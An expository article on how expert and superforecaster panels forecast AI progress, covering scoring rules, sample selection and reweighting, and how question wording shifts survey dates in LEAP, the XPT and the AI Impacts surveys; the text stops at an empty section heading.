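# Forecasting AI progress with panels of experts and superforecasters

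## What a forecasting panel is and how a forecast is scored

A forecasting panel is a group of people who give numerical estimates of how likely an event is, when it will happen, or how large a quantity will become. Researchers have run such panels on artificial intelligence (AI) for half a century. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published a poll of a lecture audience in 1973. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) counts twelve major surveys since 2006. Organisers mostly ask AI scientists, but some also ask economists, policy specialists or the general public. Since 2022, some have added superforecasters, people named for their unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting contests.

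Gruetzemacher and colleagues class panels as a judgmental method, as opposed to statistical methods such as extending a trend line. Trend lines work well where a good measure exists. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody has a comparable curve for "machines that can do any job", so people ask other people for forecasts instead. Those forecasts can be trusted only if someone can check them later, and most of the procedures described below exist to make checking possible.

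### Four ways to collect forecasts

The oldest format is the one-time expert survey. Organisers send a questionnaire to a list of specialists, in AI usually researchers who have published at leading conferences, and publish the spread of answers. A survey can reach thousands of people who know the technology at first hand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, also credits the format with this strength. Its weaknesses come from being run only once. Respondents typically get the same fee however well they forecast. And if a second survey a few years later reaches mostly different people, a shift in the typical answer may mean that researchers changed their minds or only that different researchers replied.

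In a tournament, organisers set a list of questions, competitors answer them, and the most accurate win prizes or at least public credit. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, see the main benefit as the pressure on camps that keep losing. These camps have to admit a mistake or explain it away in public, and explaining it away gets harder with each loss.

On open forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, anyone can register, choose questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The site combines the answers into a running community forecast. Prediction markets such as Manifold are similar, but participants trade on the outcome and the price serves as the probability. Sarma and colleagues find that these crowds react to news faster than annual surveys can and have a good record on short, well-specified questions. However, participants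 are self-selected, so the crowd may over-represent a particular kind of technologist. On a real-money market, a bet about 2050 also locks up the bettor's stake until 2050, so few people have a reason to correct a wrong price.

The repeated panel is the newest of the four. Organisers survey the same people repeatedly so that they can see when an individual changes her mind. The main example in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public, which are planned to continue for at least three years. Taking part requires a lot of time, as the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

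The borders between the formats are loose. LEAP pays for accuracy much as a tournament does, and open platforms host tournaments of their own.

### What makes a question answerable

The forecast "AI might transform the economy" is almost impossible to falsify. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that a forecaster who appears to be wrong can always reply that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A usable question therefore specifies an event, a date, and the source that the judge will consult. It also has resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding what counts as the outcome.

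Take a vague question of the kind that comes up in any conversation about AI: "Will AI soon be doing a lot of our work?" Here is a version that someone could resolve, modelled loosely on a topic that LEAP covers:

> In 2030, will generative AI assist at least 20% of all work hours in the United States? The answer is Yes if the latest estimate for 2030 by Bick and colleagues, as of 31 December 2031, is 20% or more. If they give a range, the midpoint counts. If they have published no figure for 2030 by then, the organisers void the question.

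The clauses about versions and midpoints address a problem that LEAP ran into. Its participants saw a historical baseline of 2%, from an early version of the paper by Bick and colleagues, the economists who produce the estimate. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues then adopted the midpoint, 4.1%. The figure had roughly doubled even though the quantity being measured had not changed. If the criteria do not specify which version counts, two forecasters with opposite views can both claim to have been right. Even a carefully drafted question can be misread, and the LEAP team dropped one about AI in school teaching hours because too many participants had misunderstood it.

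The rewritten question is precise, but it covers only assisted hours in one country according to one set of economists, and a person who worries about AI "doing our work" may have meant something else. Sarma and colleagues suspect that such narrowing biases the dates on open platforms. To make "artificial general intelligence" resolvable, a platform has to replace it with a list of concrete feats. A short list is easier to complete than the broad idea, so the forecast date comes out earlier than in surveys that use the broad idea. Any comparison of two forecasts therefore has to start with their resolution criteria.

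### Probabilities, quantiles and calibration

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. For a question about a quantity, such as the percentage of work hours, a single best guess doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so organisers often ask for quantiles. If a forecaster gives 10%, 20% and 35% as her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the outcome will be below 10%, an even chance that it will be below 20%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 35%.

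Analysts often report the forecast of "the median expert", which they find by taking each person's 50th percentile and picking the middle one. The spread around it on a chart usually shows how much the experts disagree with one another, not how uncertain each of them is. Panel members can give very similar 50th percentiles even when each is very uncertain.

One test of a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, because neither outcome of a single event can refute a 70% forecast.

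A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. If 30% of a set of questions resolve Yes, someone who answers "30%" to every one is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which questions are more likely to resolve Yes. A second forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the questions and 10% on the rest, and whose questions resolve Yes at those rates, is equally well calibrated and far more useful. A good scoring formula must give the second forecaster a better score.

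### The Brier score and why honesty pays

The usual formula is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The uninformative forecaster above averages 0.21, the useful one averages 0.09, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

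Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 25% scores 0.75² = 0.5625. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.0625. One surprise therefore makes the 10% forecaster look much worse, but it is weak evidence that she is. Over ten such questions with one surprise, she does better, with a total of 0.90 against 1.125. With two surprises she does worse, with 1.70 against 1.625. A handful of resolved questions can easily rank two people in the wrong order, which matters when an AI panel's record rests on a few dozen outcomes.

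Two conventions affect published scores. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure here, so 0.81 becomes 1.62. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the US intelligence tournament described below used this version. Tournament organisers also commonly average a person's score over all the days a question was open. Murmann and Beisemann observe that this gives an error on the first day the same weight as one on the last, although an early warning is usually more useful.

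The Brier score has one further property, and it explains why organisers trust it with money. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on what she believes, so her report does not affect it. The squared term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. She therefore expects the best score when she reports her honest belief. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Witkowski (2021) traces such rules to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted both to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters.

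It is easy to invent a scoring rule that lacks the property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a natural-looking example in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely and reports 60% expects a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports 100% instead, she expects 0.60. Under this rule, anyone who thinks one outcome is more likely than the other gets the best expected score by reporting 100% for it.

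Quantile forecasts also have proper scoring rules. For a 25th percentile, the standard rule gives a penalty of 0.25 for each unit the outcome is above the stated value and 0.75 for each unit it is below. Raising the stated value reduces the penalty if the outcome is above it and increases the penalty if the outcome is below it. These effects balance in expectation when the forecaster sees a 25% chance that the outcome will be below the stated value.

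### The logarithmic score and very small probabilities

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, so the second receives only a slightly larger penalty for a probability ten times lower.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it treats this case very differently. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

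| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.563 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the probability adds another 2.3 to the penalty. Someone who says "impossible" and turns out to be wrong receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset, so organisers who use this score need to set a minimum probability. The choice between the two formulas hardly matters for most questions, but it matters a great deal for AI catastrophes, where one person may say 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. Even if the catastrophe happened, a Brier score would barely separate a forecast of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

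Even a proper scoring rule can fail to reward honest forecasts if the prize depends on rank. Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the organisers will pay only the one with the best score. If nine of them report 60%, the tenth can report 100% and win outright if the event happens, which she thinks is 60% likely. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, described this distortion in Metaculus tournaments that paid only the top few places, and added that competitors there had a reason to keep useful information to themselves. They also found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open was not proper. Murphy and colleagues tie LEAP's rewards to proper scoring rules, which can work only for questions that resolve soon enough for the rewards to be paid.

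### Where the superforecasters came from

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists in world politics. Many of the specialists were overconfident, and they had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock did not reveal who had predicted well or badly, because he had promised the specialists anonymity to get them to take part.

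The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, then paid for a forecasting contest. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that it ran from 2011 to 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. Five academic teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions that the intelligence community had chosen, and the official measure was the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Each year it moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them "super forecasters". Tetlock and colleagues report that the super forecasters' accuracy held up, although some experts whom the project consulted had expected it to slip back towards the average, as it does for lucky winners. They say that in the second year, the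 averaged forecasts of five elite teams of twelve already beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth.

This strong record comes from a particular kind of question. AI Impacts describes the questions as mostly geopolitical, with outcomes more than a month but less than a year away. A typical one was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person during 2013. The organisers also picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Skill at these questions may well carry over to forecasting AI in 2050 or a catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance, but the tournament did not test such distant or unlikely events.

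Panels on AI borrowed from this tradition only gradually. The main exercises since 2016 are these:

- 2016: Katja Grace and colleagues survey machine-learning researchers about AI milestones and human-level machine intelligence.
- 2019: Baobao Zhang and colleagues survey researchers again, with revised milestones.
- 2020: Metaculus users are forecasting a date for artificial general intelligence on a question that stays open to revision.
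- 2021: Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissions forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems).
- 2022: The research group AI Impacts repeats the 2016 survey with slightly modified questions.
- 2022: The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brings together 169 experts and superforecasters.
- 2023: AI Impacts runs its third survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report.
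- 2025: LEAP begins its monthly surveys in June.
- 2025: The Forecasting Research Institute publishes forecasts of biosecurity risks from language models in July, and a check of the 2022 tournament's near-term accuracy in September.
- 2026: LEAP's fourth wave, on the automation of AI research itself, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

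## Choosing the experts and the superforecasters

Survey researchers invite experts from a list called the sampling frame. The list may leave out people whose views matter, and those who reply may think differently from those who don't. Superforecasters instead qualify for a panel through their forecasting records.

### Authors from machine-learning conferences

Most expert surveys before LEAP drew on the author lists of leading AI conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

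This frame is attractive because the organisers don't have to judge who counts as an expert, since peer reviewers have already done it. But a NeurIPS paper is evidence of skill in machine learning, not of knowledge about how fast hospitals or law firms adopt new software. The frame also seems to bring in many people early in their careers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed authors from three such conferences, and its expert respondents had a mean age of 32.

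Most people who are invited to take part do not respond. About 17% responded to AI Impacts in 2022 and 15% in 2023. *Expert Survey* (2025) mainly invited people who had written key publications on AI reliability and security, and 10.6% responded. *Implications for Governance* emailed 8,000 authors and offered $50 for a ten-minute survey, but only 120 (1.5%) consented. AI Impacts had usually offered $50 too, for a slightly longer survey, so the payment does not explain the lower rate.

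A low response rate causes nonresponse bias if the people who reply would answer differently from the people who don't. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys more often suspect that too many respondents are frightened of AI. Both groups probably expect powerful AI relatively soon, so over-representing either would make the forecast dates earlier.

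The evidence on whether survey respondents represent the field is mixed. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and that such researchers were more optimistic about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. In 2023 most groups responded at similar rates. A commenter in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* put the largest demographic differences in response rates at about 1.5 to 1, for example between academic and industry researchers.

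The survey would overstate concern about extinction if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If the share was roughly 40%, and researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as the others, their true share among the people invited would be about 18%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, it would be about 31%. The commenter found a threefold effect implausible because the invitation presented the survey as being about "progress in AI" and did not advertise risk. That seems right, though nobody can measure the views of people who did not answer. Even the smaller effect would lower the 40% figure by nine points, but a large minority of researchers would still be worried.

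An audience that selects itself by interest in a topic can give unrepresentative forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of people who came to a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, their median probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Self-selection very likely explains a large part of this tenfold gap, but not all of it, because the wording differed slightly and there were more than two years of AI progress between the polls.

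### LEAP's four lists

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues instead wanted the prominent people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. No single list of such people exists, so they compiled four lists.

- **Computer science:** the 200 most-cited AI authors, another 100 highly cited authors in early or mid-career, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR.
- **Economics:** highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and members of the US Economic Experts Panel, which covers prominent economists in all fields.
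- **Industry:** contributors to leading language models, and randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- **Policy:** up to five randomly chosen researchers at each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

These lists did not yield enough respondents, so the team added people such as conference speakers in economics and more staff from the same companies. The table shows the original lists, the extended lists, and the people who completed at least one survey. The last column is calculated from the others by division.

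| Field | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Participants as share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Employees of top AI labs have seen the newest systems, but they are also the hardest experts to recruit. They made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of the respondents. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year, which probably appeals more to a junior academic than to an engineer at a frontier lab.

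The table lists 280 participants, but Murphy and colleagues report a panel of 339 elsewhere in the same paper. The paper also classifies people in two ways. The table sorts them by the list on which the team found them, whereas the breakdown of the 339 (76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts) uses their current job. A much-cited academic who now works at an AI lab, for example, moves from computer science to industry. This changes the size of each group but cannot explain the 59 additional people in the total.

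The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out people who were recruited in other ways. Respondents could recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations, and the team also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. Only 12 of the *TIME* honorees are on the panel, so if this explanation is right, most of the 59 came through referrals or smaller additions.

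Referrals risk skewing a panel because people tend to recommend those who think as they do, so the team asked each respondent to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Referred people also had to meet a citation threshold or the standards of one of the other lists, though this requirement excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

### What reweighting can and cannot correct

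Pollsters deal with uneven response rates by reweighting, or counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose organisers ask 1,000 researchers, 800 from universities and 200 from AI safety groups, for the probability that AI will pass some milestone by 2030. The safety researchers are much keener to reply.

| | Invited | Replied | Average forecast of those who replied | Weight of each reply |
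|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 800 | 80 | 30% | 10 |
| Safety researchers | 200 | 80 | 60% | 2.5 |

The plain average of the 160 replies is 45%. Safety researchers make up half of the respondents but only a fifth of the people invited. If the replies are weighted to match the people invited, so that each university reply stands for ten people and each safety reply for two and a half, the average becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%.

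LEAP's team did this for several traits at once using raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample roughly matches the target on all of them. The traits were experience, age, gender, continent, education, employment at a top AI lab, and ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement about using resources to improve the world, and many people in it work on risks from AI. The team also gave each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. It took the targets from the initial lists, so the people it added later affect the results but not the targets.

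The most conspicuous imbalance was in ties to effective altruism. People with such ties made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The definition was deliberately broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or whose employer had received funding from the movement. Reweighting lowered this group's share to 12% and raised the share of top-lab employees from 8% to 16%.

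In each of the first three waves, the median effect of reweighting on an expert forecast was zero. The largest shift on any question was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' answers, and Murphy and colleagues conclude that their headline findings stand. Reweighting changes an average only if the groups that gain weight give different forecasts from the groups that lose it, and experts in LEAP's four fields, for example, gave much the same forecasts.

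This result is reassuring, but it covers only the traits that the team measured. In the invented survey, university researchers who expect fast progress might be more likely to reply than their colleagues. If the 80 who answer average 40%, but all 800 would have averaged 30%, the weighted result is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, when the true figure is 36%. The organisers can't detect the error, because their sample has exactly the right proportion of university researchers. About 93% of the people in LEAP's full frame did not take part, so a bias of this kind could be large. The result for effective altruism makes a large bias less likely, since effective altruism was the most obvious possible source.

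*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a study of AI users that relies on the same weighting technique, notes that it also requires enough people in each group. About 25 of LEAP's experts (8 per cent) are lab employees, so a weighting that doubles their influence also doubles the effect of anything unusual about them.

Weighting also cannot correct for the choice of population. Of the people LEAP's team set out to represent, 60% live in North America and 14% in Asia, and a perfectly weighted sample reproduces that mix. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers) significantly sooner than those with a degree from North America. A panel of people whom American policymakers would consult could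 therefore give later dates than a panel drawn evenly from the world's AI researchers. Either population is a reasonable choice, but the results describe the views of different groups of experts.

### Choosing people for their accuracy

Nonresponse is a minor concern for the superforecasters, unlike for the experts. Murphy and colleagues invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of highly accurate forecasters, and 60 of them, about 90%, joined the panel. The more important questions are whether the list identifies skill at all and whether that skill applies to AI.

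Most of the superforecasters come from the top 2% of the IARPA contest, and the rest qualified later by performing well on Good Judgment Open. Both groups were chosen for high scores, which can come from luck. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about eleven will get nine or ten right. If those eleven guess ten more, they will average about five. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and some experts had expected it to happen to the superforecasters. Forecasting scores depend on both skill and luck, and the more luck contributed, the more one year's top forecasters should fall back toward the average the next year.

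To test whether top forecasters are skilled or lucky, researchers can pick the best on one year's questions and score them on the next year's. Mellers and colleagues did this in a 2015 study, which Murphy and colleagues cite as the main evidence for superforecasters' skill. Over three consecutive years of geopolitical tournaments, the top forecasters did not show the decline that would be expected if they had just been lucky. But they worked in elite teams, so good colleagues and extra motivation may partly explain why they kept doing well. A superforecaster who answers a monthly survey alone may not have the same advantages.

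It is harder to say whether the skill carries over to technology. Some habits of good geopolitical forecasters are general, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, revising in small steps, and discounting confident pundits. Superforecasters can also read expert surveys and weigh them without a professional stake in the answer. And many questions about AI are partly political. How quickly a country will adopt AI, or whether governments would contain a dangerous system, depends at least as much on institutions as on algorithms.

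Past frequencies are most useful for events that have happened many times, such as the fall of a government or the collapse of a ceasefire. There is no such record of machines learning to do scientific research. Selecting superforecasters by their contest results may also introduce a bias. On questions that close within a year, predicting little change is often right, so a contest made up of such questions may reward people who are slow to expect dramatic change. That habit could make their forecasts less accurate in a field where a benchmark can go from almost unsolved to solved in a year or two.

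Direct evidence comparing the accuracy of experts and superforecasters is limited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so lacking specialist knowledge did not make the superforecasters clearly less accurate on questions up to three years out.

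LEAP's public panel provides a smaller test. It has about 1,400 Americans, most of whom had taken part in earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues matched 832 of them to their scores on 24 short-term questions about topics such as the weather and share prices, then compared the AI forecasts of the more accurate half with those of the less accurate half. The forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 50% of the 68 comparisons. The more accurate half expected less progress in 28% and more in 22%. At least among ordinary participants, choosing people for short-term accuracy does not tilt a panel's AI forecasts towards faster or slower progress.

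### Who took part in the 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters each made up about half of the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Published accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.

"Expert" has a broader meaning in the XPT than in the AI Impacts surveys. The organisers wanted people who knew about any of several threats to humanity, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, gives climatologists and nuclear policy specialists as examples. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, so readers need to know whether an "expert" forecast from the XPT comes from those specialists or from the whole expert group.

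Recruitment was also more open than LEAP's. At least one participant, who said they were neither an academic nor a superforecaster, applied after seeing the tournament mentioned on Astral Codex Ten, and the organisers accepted them. Another believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster by mistake. These anecdotes don't show how common such cases were, but they are a reason not to treat the labels "expert" and "superforecaster" as exact.

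The more serious objection is that the experts were already worried about existential risk before the tournament. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Some of the gap between the groups' forecasts may therefore reflect who signed up rather than what the experts knew. The tournament also ran from June to October, and few people will spend months forecasting human extinction if they don't take the subject seriously.

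A defender of the experts can reply that the causation may run the other way, with people who study these risks closely becoming alarmed and then seeking out others who share their concern. Both probably happen, and the attendance figures cannot distinguish between them. Researchers who conclude early on that extinction from AI is unrealistic will usually work on something else, so even a perfectly representative sample of existential-risk specialists would contain few sceptics.

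Halving the weight of people with ties to effective altruism left LEAP's forecasts almost unchanged, but the same reweighting might have a larger effect on the XPT's. LEAP's forecasts were about benchmarks, investment, drug discovery and the use of AI at work. Two people can agree on all of these and still disagree widely about whether AI will kill everyone, the question on which a recruit's prior worries would matter most.

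## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every job. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every job. Both groups came from the same list of researchers and were assigned their question at random, so nearly all of the 69-year difference must come from the questions rather than the choice of experts.

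### What AI Impacts asks

The AI Impacts surveys are useful for studying this problem because the team has kept most questions the same since 2016 and has built small experiments into them. The first three waves ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave, which the team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives respondents three instructions for the "every task" question, which is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They should also consider whether machines could do the work, even if no one uses them for it, and assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".

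The "every job" question is about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The question has the same jury exception and instruction about feasibility, but not the instruction about disruption to science. Before they reach it, respondents also give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for that too.

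The team also randomly assigns each respondent one of two answer formats for the whole survey. Half see three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take until the event is that likely. The other half see three future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and say how likely the event is by each.

### From three answers to one curve

Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team finds the gamma distribution curve that comes closest to those three answers. The curve shows the probability that the event has happened by any given year, starting at zero, rising, and leveling off at 100%. One number sets the curve's shape, and another stretches it along the time axis. The team then averages everyone's curves year by year.

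Suppose there are only two respondents. Ines expects HLMI soon, and gives 3 years for 10%, 10 years for 50% and 23 years for 90%. Karl gives 20, 60 and 140 years. A gamma curve with shape 2 has the formula

probability within t years = 1 − (1 + t/s)e^(−t/s)

where s is the scale. With s = 6 the curve passes within one percentage point of all three of Ines's answers, and with s = 36 it does the same for Karl's. After 22 years Ines's curve stands at 88% and Karl's at 13%. Their average is about 50%, so the headline would be "a 50% chance within 22 years".

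| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Karl | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Average of the two curves | 5 | 22 | 108 |

Neither of them believes the headline figure, which also depends on averaging the curves. The same answers would give 35 years if their two 50% dates were averaged instead. The early part of an averaged curve mostly reflects the people who expect the event soonest. Karl, for example, adds almost nothing to the 10% that the average reaches after five years. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which could come from a fifth of respondents giving it a 50% chance and the rest giving it none.

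*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement calls. Every gamma curve eventually gets to 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks the event may never happen. If she says 5%, 8% and 10% for the three fixed years, the fitted curve will still cross 50% at some remote date that she never gave. This matters much more for FAOL than for HLMI. In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 93 years off, while the furthest year on the fixed-years form was usually 50 years off. Many of the individual 50% dates behind the 93-year figure must have come from the fitted curves rather than from researchers' answers.

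### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Both answer formats collect points on the same curve, so a consistent forecaster would produce the same curve in either format. If Ines had seen the fixed years, she should have answered roughly 50%, 85% and nearly 100%. Karl should have answered 3%, 11% and 40%.

In practice, respondents' forecasts differ a lot by format. In 2023, those who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance on it within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

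Nobody has established why. The fixed-probabilities form may lead respondents to assume that the event will happen. A researcher who has to give a year for 90% must suppose that the probability will eventually get that high, whereas on the fixed-years form she can express doubt by writing 20% next to the 50-year mark. The years listed on the form may also influence the answers. Someone who is uncertain and sees 10, 20 and 50 years may think the middle of that range is a sensible answer, and people tend to be cautious about giving high probabilities to anything only ten years away. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team says it does not know which format is more accurate.

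Changing the question's format, without changing the definition of HLMI, can double the forecast waiting time. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts at least measures the effect. An organiser who used only one format would publish either 2040 or 2057, and readers couldn't tell that the other format would have given the other date.

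### How the dates moved between waves

The table's dates for the latest wave come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
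| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts give 2059 as the 2022 forecast for HLMI. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that figure, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Grace described the same result as a timeline about eight years shorter, because she counted the years remaining, which fell from 45 to 37. But six years had passed, so the wait would have fallen by six years even if forecasters hadn't changed their minds. The calendar date is therefore the better guide to whether opinions changed.

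Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a little over a year apart, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. ChatGPT came out in between, which makes a real change of opinion plausible, but the survey also added new publication venues. Respondents from those venues held much the same opinions as the rest, so they are unlikely to account for the drop. The largest demographic difference that the team reports is also too small to explain it. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even going from a sample with none of them to a sample of only them would not quite produce a thirteen-year drop. The change also appears within a single answer format, since it was statistically significant among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.0001). In 2023, even the format that produces later dates gave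 a wait of 34 years, which was shorter than the wait from both formats combined in 2022.

The FAOL date has moved more than the HLMI date, first 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. These swings reflect smaller changes of opinion than their size suggests, because the FAOL curve is flatter. In 2023 the HLMI curve rose from 10% to 50% over 20 years, about two percentage points a year, while the FAOL curve took 79 years, about half a point a year. If every researcher had raised their probabilities by five points, the HLMI date would have moved earlier by two or three years and the FAOL date by about ten. The FAOL date is also noisier because fewer people answer that question (774 in 2023, against 1,714 for HLMI).

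Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than either. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI doing each task moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks comparable with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023. Part of this shift was unavoidable, since a respondent in 2023 can't answer "2020", however early the 2016 forecast was. So a researcher can move the date for "every task" more than a decade earlier without changing her mind much about any task on the list.

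For December 2024, Portfolio reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied (10%), of whom 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its list. If that has got worse since 2023, the difference in who was on the list could have slightly increased or reduced the change from 2047 to 2042.

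### Why "every job" comes decades after "every task"

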